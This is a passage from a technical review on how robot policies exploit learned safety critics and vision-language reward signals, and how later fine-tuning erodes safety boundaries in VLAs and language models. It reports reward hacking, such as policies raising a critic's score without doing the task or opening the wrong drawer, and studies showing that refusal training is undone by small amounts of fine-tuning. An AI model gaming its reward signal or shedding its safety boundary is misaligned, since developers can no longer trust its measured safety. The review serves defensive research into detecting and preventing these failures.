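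*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a related failure. The method switches from a task policy to a pre-trained safety policy when it detects danger. The robot made no mistakes in three training runs with one safety policy, but more than 25 with another. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control, so the method had recognised the danger but switched too late. The paper attributes this to the safety policy having had little training on the states and actions involved.

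Some drift is unavoidable when a robot learns a new task. It becomes more dangerous if the critic is too optimistic about unfamiliar states, because optimisation then pushes the policy towards them. In an extreme case, the simulated car drove into an unrecorded rectangle because its world model predicted an escape.

### How far ahead an imperfect model can plan

A more accurate world model might seem to solve this problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that anything short of a perfect ranking of policies leaves some room for exploitation. The paper calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, for which:

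J_real(A) > J_real(B), but J_model(B) > J_model(A)

J is a policy's expected discounted total reward. A is better in reality, but a developer who relied on the model would choose B.

The proof uses small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change form an exploitable pair. Such pairs are absent only if every small change pushes both values in the same direction, and the paper proves that the model and reality then rank all policies identically. So if the policy set includes every small variation of at least one policy, any model that ranks policies differently from reality is exploitable, except in trivial cases where all policies have the same value. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

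A finite list of policies may not be safe either. Earlier work on reward functions showed that a finite list nearly always allows an imperfect substitute that never reverses a ranking, but the 2026 paper gives a counterexample to the same claim for world models.

These results don't say how harmful a reversal is or whether training will find it. The paper therefore also defines ε-exploitation, which counts a reversal only if the model and reality each prefer a different policy by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such reversal can occur as long as 1/(1 − γ), the effective planning horizon, is no longer than:

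H = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

The model error δ is the largest error, over all states and actions, in the model's probability for any set of next states. The table uses ε = 1, so it leaves out reversals worth no more than one step of maximum reward.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon H | Highest safe γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

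Planning about nine times further ahead requires a model 100 times more accurate. The paper also gives a simpler rule, that a horizon shorter than √(ε/δ) is safe. At γ = 0.99 the horizon is 100 steps, so this rule does not rule out reversals as large as 10,000δ.

This guarantee is hard to use for a robot because it depends on the worst-case error. If a world model is accurate everywhere except for one imagined escape, δ can still be close to 1, which leaves a safe horizon of about two steps. The theory also covers only expected sums of reward over finite sets of states and actions, whereas a latent safety filter uses continuous states and the smallest future margin. For such filters, the formula is useful as a warning about long horizons, but not for choosing γ.

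### Lower cost, shorter journeys

A limit on cost rewards inactivity unless the task reward outweighs it, because a parked car rarely hits anything. The results of VLM-Safe-RL show how hard it is to separate safety from inactivity. In their September study, Tetteh and Fleming compared the method, including its bonus for images that match the safe captions, with the same kind of constrained training without the VLM. The catastrophe rate in the table is the share of test episodes whose cost exceeded four times the limit.

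| Simulation | Training runs per method | Catastrophe rate without VLM | Catastrophe rate with VLM-Safe-RL | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

On MetaDrive Hard, which has the densest traffic and the largest map, the rate fell by 12.2 points, and nine of the ten matched training runs improved. But 28.6 per cent of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for the baseline. In many of these episodes, the car may hardly have driven.

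The improvement in average return from −653 to −468 could come from better driving or from inactivity. Runs with high costs also had very low returns, so a car that does almost nothing and ends near zero raises the average too. When the episodes with no cost and little return are left out, the catastrophe rate is 27.2 per cent with VLM-Safe-RL and 33.3 per cent without it, so about half of the gap remains. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody knows what would have happened if the inactive cars had driven.

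Tetteh and Fleming say that the inactive episodes were concentrated in two training runs, but inactivity was more widespread than two failed runs would suggest. Of the method's 500 test episodes, 143 (28.6 per cent) were inactive, and those two runs contain only 100 episodes. At least 43 inactive episodes must therefore come from the other eight runs, which is about 11 per cent of those runs' episodes and twice the baseline's rate. Inactivity is still unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because nine of the ten runs improved.

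The caption bonus could have encouraged inactivity, because it depends on the image and not on whether the car is moving, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't isolate its effect. When they repeated the training on MetaDrive Hard with five runs, the catastrophe rate was 27.6 per cent, much closer to the baseline, so chance also affects the results. On MetaDrive Easy, all three runs got worse and the average return fell from −307 to −845. They haven't identified why.

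The FormulaOne results show the link between cost and distance more clearly. Tetteh and Fleming tested 20 policies for 50 episodes each, and none completed any of the track's seven stages. An unconstrained policy travelled an average of 5.69 distance units per episode at a cost of 342, while VLM-Safe-RL travelled 2.31 units at a cost of 15.7. Across the average results of six methods, the correlation between cost and distance was 0.98.

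Distance travelled doesn't explain every difference in cost. CPO travelled 2.23 units, slightly less than VLM-Safe-RL, but had a cost of 38.9. None of these policies could do the task, so a lower cost doesn't show that one drives more safely than another. The choice of baseline could also reverse the result. In a separate test, VLM-Safe-RL's average cost was 22.1, lower than one baseline's 108.6 but higher than the 10.7 of another with more closely matched training settings.

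### The wrong drawer

A signal based on camera images can improve while the danger stays the same. If a robot with only a forward-facing camera reverses towards an obstacle, the image may look safe. The CLIP score from the FormulaOne tests partly reflects how much of the track is visible, so a policy might raise it by pointing the camera at the track.

Most experiments on this problem involve task rewards rather than safety critics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a robot assembly task using only a VLM's judgement of success. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the assembly. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that policies trained with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly because they learned to raise the predicted progress without solving the task. These general-purpose models missed brief events, misjudged objects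 that were partly out of view, and gave credit when an object was only close to its goal. A safety signal with the same weaknesses could miss a quick collision or a hand hidden behind a box.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a less obvious failure. They told a robot arm to open the middle drawer and fine-tuned its policy with Robometer, a model that judges success from images. The simulator separately recorded which drawer had opened. Before fine-tuning, the robot succeeded in 17.2 per cent of runs and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent.

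| Training signal | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another image-based model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion from the simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm. Robometer training raised success from 10.8 to 17.5 per cent. It also raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed.

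Training can make a failure more common even when the signal correctly ranks it below success. A simple model of cautious fine-tuning multiplies each outcome's frequency by e^(score/T), then rescales the frequencies so they add up to 100 per cent. The constant T controls how far the policy can move from its starting behaviour. The example below uses invented scores and T = 0.5.

| Outcome | Before training | Score | After training |
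|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 20% | 0.8 | 44% |
| Task completed with a hidden harm | 10% | 0.7 | 18% |
| Task not completed | 70% | 0.1 | 38% |

The hidden harm becomes more common because it scores far higher than the usual alternative of getting nothing done. Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of blocks would lead the robot to stack the wrong block. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

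An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem. Robometer distinguished successes from all failures with an AUC of 0.850, but from wrong-drawer failures with an AUC of only 0.539. Most failures involved little progress and were easy to recognise, so they dominated the overall figure. Developers of a safety critic should likewise measure its accuracy on harmful actions that complete the task separately from its accuracy on obvious crashes.

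Luo and colleagues fixed the signal by redrawing each image with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its starting position, so opening the upper drawer earned no reward. Wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and success rose by 14.1 points. This works for a task reward, but in a safety signal the same change would hide the damage that the signal is meant to detect. For example, the redrawn image would show a broken vase back on its shelf.

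### Several critics instead of one

A common defence against selection error is to train several critics and use the lowest safety score for each action. If the critics' errors are independent, adding a second critic reduces the average overestimate for the highest-scoring of 50 actions from 2.25σ to about 1.2σ, and using five reduces it to about 0.2σ. With ten critics, the highest-scoring action is underestimated by about 0.4σ on average, so the policy may become too cautious.

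Real critics rarely make independent errors. In Cao and Bansal's test, the car on the slippery surface hit an obstacle even though the members of its ensemble agreed with each other. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a world model's predictions can be biased even in familiar situations. Gao and colleagues found that their method, which uses a memory of unsafe states, corrected the bias more accurately than a method based on paired critics. The rise in unfinished runs with UNISafe suggests that pessimism can also encourage inactivity.

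### Fresh data for the critic

Retraining the critic on the current policy's behaviour addresses drift more directly. If the policy enters a region that the critic wrongly rates as safe, the resulting collisions become new training examples. ShieldVLA keeps training its critic for this reason. Based on its analysis of late switches, *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* also recommends training the safety policy further during exploration.

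The evidence that retraining the critic stops gaming is still mostly indirect. The tests of ShieldVLA don't compare its critic with a frozen one. Retraining also requires the robot to make a mistake before the critic can learn from it, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a kitchen. Retraining can't correct wrong labels either. If a VLM labels a dangerous image as safe, training on more images mislabeled the same way will make the critic more confident in the error.

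### Screening the training data

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) try to keep misleading experiences out of the training data. Their method, MCVL, first trains a reward model and a value function on examples that contain no gaming. When the reward for a new step differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL trains two copies of the agent, one with the step and one without it. It then scores the two resulting policies with the current reward model and value function, which stay frozen during the comparison. MCVL keeps the step only if learning from it doesn't lower the score.

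In one test, an agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gives it 5 points for a move that helps push the box down. An ordinary agent learns to use the tile repeatedly. MCVL predicts that learning from the tile would reduce upward movement. The frozen evaluator gives higher scores for upward movement, so MCVL rejects the update. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, MCVL did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary agents exploited the faulty reward.

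Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's error is at most ε, accepting a step leads to a forecast policy at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would. The guarantee covers only single decisions, so small losses could still accumulate. The method also needs the forecast. It was unreliable when the researchers compared policies after a single update instead, because the evaluator had already learned to assign value to the gaming by the time the policy changed.

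Screening may matter less than the initial data. In five of the seven tasks, an agent with a frozen reward model and no screening also matched the agent trained on the true reward. Screening helped most where the frozen model contained errors. On the robot tasks, screening made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

MCVL can't detect gaming that its evaluator already rates highly. In another grid world, an agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The MCVL agent avoided the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of what was really happening. A robot with a misleading camera would have no such model. MCVL also extends algorithms that store and reuse old steps, so it can't be applied directly to ShieldVLA's policy, which learns only from new ones. Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on faulty rewards but not on learned safety critics, so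 it is not yet known whether the method can protect a safety boundary.

### A signal that training never uses

A developer can keep one measurement out of training and use it only to check the policy. Luo and colleagues discovered the wrong-drawer failures by checking the simulator's record of the drawers, which the Robometer reward did not use. The FormulaOne results also relied on a separate check: one group of VLM-Safe-RL policies had an average return of 31.8 near the end of training, but their return was only 0.06 in a test without the caption bonus.

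The separate signal should fail in different ways from the training signal. A contact sensor is a good check on a camera-based critic, but a second VLM that views the same images may make the same mistakes. The developer also needs a measure of progress, such as distance travelled or tasks completed without a violation, to detect inactivity.

This defence detects gaming but doesn't prevent it, and it weakens if the developer uses the test results to choose between policies. If 50 saved versions of a policy are equally safe, the one with the best result will look better than it is by about 2.25 times the standard deviation of the measurement error. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version on new episodes.

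## What later fine-tuning does to the boundary

A robot policy rarely keeps the weights that its developer tested. A customer may fine-tune it to load a different dishwasher, and the developer may update it a month later. If the robot then does something dangerous, the accident can have any of three causes, though people tend to describe them all as eroded safety. A repair that works for one cause may do nothing for the others.

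### Lost, unconnected or out of date

A safety boundary is lost if, for example, a robot that used to refuse to push a fork into a socket does it after more training. Strictly speaking, only this kind of loss is erosion, and showing it requires running the same test before and after the training.

Knowledge is unconnected if the VLM inside the policy would correctly answer a question about forks and sockets, but the arm's movements never depended on the answer. Such a robot can look safe at first because it is too clumsy to hit the socket. Further training improves its aim and exposes the danger that was already there.

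Even if fine-tuning leaves a separate critic's weights intact, the critic becomes out of date when the new policy takes the robot into states that the critic's training data didn't cover. Suppose a critic learned about braking from cars driving at up to 10 m/s, and places the boundary 10 m from the wall. Fine-tuning for faster deliveries then raises the speed to 15 m/s, at which the car needs 22.5 m to stop. If the critic still accepts a distance of 11 m, it is badly wrong, but it would pass any test based on the old recordings. SQRL's safety proof rules this situation out by assuming that the early data cover everything the robot meets later.

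### Same movement, different meaning

HazardArena is the most careful test so far of whether a VLA moves differently when a task is dangerous. Chen and colleagues wrote 51 hazardous scenarios in seven categories, from fire and electricity to privacy and property, and used ten in their main experiment. Each hazardous task has safe versions that need the same skill in the same room. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray in the safe version and on a hob in the hazardous one. If it succeeds with the tray but not the hob, the failure is probably not due to a lack of skill.

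The researchers fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the safe tasks, with no hazardous instructions at all. They then recorded how far each robot got:

- Attempt: the gripper comes within 10 cm of the relevant object.
- Commit: the gripper or the object reaches a position from which harm is about to follow, such as the space just above the hob.
- Completion: the simulator registers the task as done.

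The table averages the published results over the ten tasks.

| VLA | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed | Safe tasks, commit | Hazardous tasks, commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 14% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 68% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 66% | 61% |

OpenVLA-OFT completed the fewest hazardous tasks, but it rarely completed the safe ones either. Dividing the hazardous completion rate by the safe completion rate corrects for this. A policy that ignored danger would have a ratio of about 1, and a capable policy that always refused hazardous tasks would have a ratio of 0. The four ratios are 0.90, 0.87, 0.82 and 0.91, so none of the VLAs took much account of danger.

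The task of putting an egg in a microwave is a partial exception. NORA reached the commit stage in 8 per cent of runs, against 48 per cent for the safe twins. This could reflect some caution, or the egg could be harder to handle. Chen and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation for most gaps between twins.

### Refusal on a real arm

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0 on a real Franka arm, using an unlit cigarette, an unplugged power strip and a soft mannequin in place of the baby. They ran 100 trials for each instruction. They also trained a second version on an equal mixture of safe demonstrations and refusals. In the refusals, the robot begins the task, approaches the danger and turns back before the commit stage.

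| Kind of task | Hazard completed, no refusals in training | Hazard completed, refusals added | Safe task completed, no refusals in training | Safe task completed, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 82% | 0% | 89% | 83% |
| Putting something into an outlet | 25% | 1% | 33% | 33% |
| Throwing away a cigarette | 33% | 0% | 37% | 55% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 17% | 1% | 29% | 31% |
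| Throwing away valuables | 41% | 0% | 42% | 35% |
| **Average** | **39.6%** | **0.4%** | **46.0%** | **47.4%** |

The ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.01 while the robot performed the safe tasks just as well as before. This is a striking result for an intervention that takes fairly little work, since a program generates the refusals. But the table gives only completed hazards, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating a low completion rate as refusal unless the robot also rarely starts hazardous tasks. In simulation, π0 rarely started them after refusal training, which cut its hazardous commits from 61 to 6 per cent and its completed hazards from 33 to 4 per cent.

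The remaining failures in simulation were concentrated in tasks where the safe and hazardous versions look and sound alike, such as handing something to a baby. An average failure rate of 4 per cent over ten tasks could mean 20 per cent on two of them and zero on the rest. Refusal training worked well for outlets, stoves and flammable liquids, where a single object or word indicates the danger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy partly learned to match surface patterns. HazardArena also generates its refusals and its tests from the same scenario templates, so the low failure rates don't show that the robot would refuse kinds of hazard it wasn't trained on.

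### Why this is mostly unconnected knowledge

In HazardArena, hazardous completions rose during safe-only fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that the policies lost a safety boundary. Their early versions completed few tasks of either kind. Losing a boundary would require an earlier version that did the safe task well and refused its hazardous twin, and Chen and colleagues report no such version.

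The evidence for this knowledge is indirect because it comes from a separate VLM, not the one inside the robot policies. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B the instruction and a camera image and asked it to judge the danger. It recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard and 93 per cent of the hazards to people. It recognised none of the property hazards, and in one example rated the risk of throwing away valuables at only 0.1 out of 1. So VLMs can recognise many of these dangers, but Chen and colleagues suggest that training on actions suppresses or bypasses what a policy's own VLM knows. Questioning that VLM about the same scenes before and after robot training would test this directly.

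### A loss with nothing to hold the boundary

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to reduce a single number:

L(θ) = average error on the new task's examples

A boundary affects this number only if the examples include situations where it matters. If the examples contain no refusals, a change that weakens refusal doesn't make the number worse, and the program keeps the change if it helps with the task at all.

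A model with two weights, m and h, shows how this can happen. The score for carrying out an instruction is m in a safe scene and m + h in a hazardous one, and the probability of acting is 1 / (1 + e^−score). A negative h makes the policy less likely to act in a hazardous scene than in a safe one.

| Stage | m | h | Acts in safe scenes | Acts in hazardous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | −3 | 73% | 12% |
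| After training on safe tasks only | 4 | −3 | 98% | 73% |
| After adding refusals | 4 | −6 | 98% | 12% |

Training on safe examples leaves h at −3 because they never involve it. The policy still becomes dangerous, because its general tendency to act now outweighs the caution. Adding refusals corrects this by lowering h, with no loss of skill. If h had started at 0, the policy would have acted equally often in both kinds of scene at every stage, which is close to what HazardArena found.

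Real networks don't store caution in a separate weight, so fine-tuning can also alter the equivalent of h. Reinforcement learning on task reward alone has the same gap, so it would not protect the caution of a policy trained with ShieldVLA.

### Language models that stopped refusing

The clearest evidence that later fine-tuning can erode a safety boundary comes from language models, because researchers can count refusals before and after training. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten adversarial examples could undo a model's safety training, and that even harmless data could weaken it.

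Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested the effect of fine-tuning on harmless data in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They gave each model extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test, then fine-tuned it on ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, for the versions trained on about 10,000 safety examples. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

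| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| Llama, LoRA | 0% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, all weights | 0% | 67.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 0% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

A Llama version trained on only 256 safety examples reached 85.7 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones. Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild, but this is truer of Qwen than of Llama. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, fell from 63 to 47 per cent after 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000, barely better than guessing. Qwen's score fell only from 74 to 69 per cent after 100 examples. Its loss of refusal is therefore stronger evidence that safety is unusually fragile, since training as harsh as Llama's would damage almost any ability.

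Screening the new data helped only partly. In the Llama version with 256 safety examples, using one selection method to choose the 100 examples least in conflict with safety reduced the share of unsafe answers from 83.0 to 54.2 per cent.

Much of the caution seems to survive inside the model, as h does in the two-weight example. Guo and colleagues decoded the model's internal states layer by layer and found that refusal words still gained strength in the later layers, but compliance words gained more. Copying the last layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9 per cent of the preference for refusing, which they take as evidence that the last layer causes the failure. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it should transfer the safe model's answer wherever in the network the damage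 began.

The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 safety examples did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Just starting the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in the more heavily trained Llama.

### Training on harmful data

Fine-tuning on harmful data actively weakens a safety boundary rather than just failing to reinforce it. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a small vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. They then asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored the worst of three answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 100. On questions with images, the average score rose from 1.4 before fine-tuning to 70.7 after. The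 fine-tuned model averaged 41.2 on text-only questions.

With LoRA's smallest setting, the score was 1.2 on text-only questions and 39.1 on questions with images. A developer who tested only text would have seen no problem. The two sets of questions differed in content, so images may not account for the whole gap. The result still matters for robots, which act on what their cameras show.

Gulati and Raval also report that a mixture with only 10 per cent harmful data produced a score of 39.12 ± 1.51. They give exactly the same figure for the smallest LoRA setting with entirely harmful data, so one of the two may be a copying error. The study covers one model and one round of fine-tuning, and it did not test a robot.

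### What fades inside a VLA

Fine-tuning can also weaken a policy's understanding of tasks, which a boundary based on meaning would depend on. In *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2026) followed π0 through 30,000 steps of training on simulated household tasks. At seven points, they tested how well the internal states from which the policy computes its actions could be matched to the written instruction. Matching accuracy was 62.74 per cent before fine-tuning. It then fell sharply, partly recovered, fell again and never returned to its starting level.

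Success on the familiar tasks rose almost throughout training, but success on altered versions of those tasks rose and then fell, much as the matching score did. A developer tracking only the familiar tasks would have missed the decline. The six trained versions ranked in nearly the same order by matching score and by success on the altered tasks (a rank correlation of 0.943), although six versions from a single training run are weak evidence.

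Other studies disagree about how much VLAs forget, partly because they test it differently. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that these models forget little. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models which forgot almost nothing in familiar scenes lost a great deal in altered ones. None of this work measures safety, but hazards usually involve unfamiliar scenes, so it would be unwise to assume that a safety boundary has survived because a skill has.

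### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards good answers among those the model itself produces. Reinforcement learning might therefore disturb old behaviour less, and *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that it does. In one test, OpenVLA learned to pick up a can, and the researchers measured how well it could still open and close drawers, which is a skill rather than a safety boundary.

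The closest comparison for safety comes from language models. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. On average, the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply fell by 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.75 points after supervised fine-tuning.

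The average for reinforcement learning includes a mathematics model that started out answering about 60 per cent of the prompts harmfully. That model had little safety behaviour to lose, and it improved. A fairer comparison uses only the models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The rates below combine the five published sets of prompts.

| Model | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Before further training | 9.8% |
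| Reinforcement learning | 13.8% |
| Supervised, OpenThinker | 25.0% |
| Supervised, s1.1 | 44.1% |

Reinforcement learning still did much better, but it did change safety. The training data also differed, because other teams had trained the two supervised models on their own collections of worked solutions. This comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

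Cho and colleagues also prove that safety is unaffected if success at the task is statistically independent of safety. That assumption is plausible for arithmetic, but much less so for a robot whose quickest route passes close to a person, because the dangerous route earns more reward. The proof also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them, which is how training on one task damages behaviour on another.

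*Bait* (2026) reports that several studies have found that reinforcement learning with a harmful reward does more damage than supervised fine-tuning on harmful examples, partly because the model keeps its abilities.

### The experiment that robotics lacks

To test directly whether later fine-tuning erodes a robot's safety boundary, researchers would train a policy to follow a constraint, confirm that it works, fine-tune the policy on a new task, and measure the constraint again. No published study appears to have done this. HazardArena's refusal-trained π0 would be a good subject because its boundary has already been measured and the next step is only to fine-tune it on another round of safe demonstrations.

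*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how later training affects a safety boundary, using a hand-written cost function. A simulated robot arm learned a series of tasks beside a coffee mug that it must not tip over. When the arm was trained with CPO, a constrained training method, violations jumped as the task changed from turning a tap to pressing a button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same.

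Violations jumped again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. The arm had already trained on that task, so this jump looks more like forgetting than clumsiness at a new task, which could explain the earlier jump. It happened even though tipped mugs were penalized throughout training, so a developer who removed the penalty could expect worse.

### Replaying safety examples

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into every later round of training, so that weakening the boundary raises the loss. A few examples can be enough in language models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which models often responded safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts when about 5 per cent of their training examples were refusals. HazardArena used 50 per cent, and its researchers don't report whether fewer would be enough.

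The choice of examples matters as well as the number. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that fixed refusal phrases are fragile under further fine-tuning. Gulati and Raval tried to repair their damaged model with about 2,000 harmless examples from an unrelated subject, but its score fell only from 70.7 to 40.8. For a robot, the failures in HazardArena suggest including both members of each pair, so that the policy can't learn to refuse whenever it sees a knife or a baby.

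Replay of robot skills has had mixed results. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training only on new tasks reduced success on the old ones from 90.8 to 16.6 per cent. On a different simulated robot, replaying the policy's own recordings raised success on old tasks from 21.4 to 36.0 per cent, still below the 51.6 per cent it achieved before the new training. Such recordings are easy to make, but they can preserve a safety boundary only if the policy already had one when it made them.

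### Limiting how far the weights move

A developer who no longer has the safety data can instead penalise change. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds this term to the loss:

μ · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ is an estimate of how much the old behaviour depends on that weight, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with Fᵢ = 10 that moves by 0.1 adds the same penalty as one with Fᵢ = 0.1 that moves by 1. The policy can therefore learn by changing the weights that mattered least to the old behaviour.

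EWC preserves the old policy's behavior, whether safe or unsafe. Coursey and colleagues added EWC to a policy that had never been penalized for breaking a speed limit, and it made little difference to safety. The total cost fell from 7,368 to 6,423 for a simulated two-legged running robot and rose from 9,181 to 11,062 for a four-legged one. When they also subtracted the cost from the reward, a combination they call Safe EWC, the totals fell to 393 and 312.

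In the coffee mug experiment, Safe EWC avoided the jumps in violations, but the arm completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. An arm that does very little is unlikely to tip the mug, so this result can't show whether the arm remembered the boundary. A related method did better on a real robot. In experiments described in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), combining safe reinforcement learning with a penalty on changes to important weights reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control.

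Freezing most of the weights is a stricter version of the same idea. It slowed the loss of refusal in Guo and colleagues' models, but the protection weakened as the data grew. For robots, *Actions as Language* (2025) reports that a VLM trained to control an arm with LoRA alone kept its core abilities, in a study with more than 800 real-world trials. But preserving the VLM's knowledge doesn't ensure that the arm's actions reflect it. Three of the four VLAs in HazardArena were also trained with LoRA, and their ratios of hazardous to safe completions were about as high as that of π0, which was trained with no weights frozen.

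Xu and colleagues add a loss term to keep the policy's internal states tied to the meaning of the instruction, as represented by a frozen text encoder. This raised π0's average success rate on four simulated tasks from 36.1 to 43.8 per cent, and also helped on a real two-armed robot. They haven't tested whether it makes a policy more careful.

During safety training, developers can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for weights that keep the safety reward high even if somebody changes them slightly. Two language models trained this way kept more of their safety reward after fine-tuning on Alpaca. This approach is attractive for developers who release a model and can't control what customers do with it.

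### Keeping a separate critic current

A boundary outside the policy avoids this kind of damage. *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) reports that in air hockey tests with Octo, the unprotected policy's violations increased as fine-tuning went on, while the separate ATACOM layer kept working. The layer's limits came from equations that still held after each update.

A learned critic needs more upkeep. After each policy change, a developer can run the new policy slowly or in simulation, collect the states it now visits near the boundary, and train the critic on them together with earlier failures. *Who Improves the Robot?* adds that developers need to check old safety labels against the robot's present dynamics and sensors. For example, a distance once labelled safe can be too short after the brakes wear.

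The developer can also keep the previous critic and examine any state where it disagrees with the new one, since the new critic may have learned something or lost something the previous one had learned.

To catch semantic hazards, HazardArena tested an external VLM as a guard that freezes the robot when it judges the next step harmful. Fine-tuning the policy doesn't affect this guard. But Qwen3-VL-32B, as the guard, missed the property hazards, took about three seconds per judgement, and raised false alarms in a third of the safe fire scenes.

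## Testing the boundary before and after each change

Updating a critic or replaying safety examples may keep a boundary working, but a developer can only confirm this by testing. A boundary can stop protecting the robot even if its own weights never change, so the developer needs to take the same measurements before and after each change rather than test once before delivery.

### Three tests in order

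1. Test the signal on recordings, using labels that came from somewhere else.
2. Test the boundary on states where the developer has found out whether harm was still avoidable.
3. Test the policy and the boundary together, set up as the robot will use them.

The order matters because later tests may not reveal a fault in the signal. If a VLM overlooks broken glass, a critic trained on its scores can reproduce them perfectly and still miss the glass.

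For the signal test, the recordings should come from policies that never received the signal, as in the audit of the CLIP captions. Comparing the signal with something trivial is also useful. Tetteh and Fleming calculated two simple image statistics, pixel variance and edge density, which need no captions or neural network. Before a collision, pixel variance changed roughly half as much as the CLIP score, and edge density roughly two-thirds as much. With only three policies, the researchers couldn't establish that CLIP did better.

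To test the boundary, a developer can restart a simulator from states that the current policy visits and let the fallback policy try to avoid harm. If it succeeds, harm was avoidable. A failure means the state is probably doomed, but a better controller might have escaped, so this method can overstate how many doomed states the critic misses. It also helps to keep the old test states when collecting new ones. A critic that does well on the old states but badly on the new ones is out of date. If its results on the old states have become worse, retraining has probably erased something it had learned.

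The policy test uses whole runs, with the safety filter on if the robot will have one in use. Some runs should begin in ordinary conditions and others close to a hazard. For hazards that depend on meaning, the developer also needs matched safe and hazardous tasks, as in HazardArena.

Not every change requires all three tests.

| Change | What can go wrong | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Policy or critic weights | The robot reaches states that the critic misjudges | Boundary and policy, plus the signal if it will label new data |
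| Camera | The signal and the critic receive different images | All three |
| Tool | A longer tool hits objects that the bare arm would miss | All three |
| Load | The robot needs more room to stop | Boundary and policy |
| Task | The robot meets new scenes, or a familiar object becomes dangerous | All three |

### The same accuracy, ten times the errors

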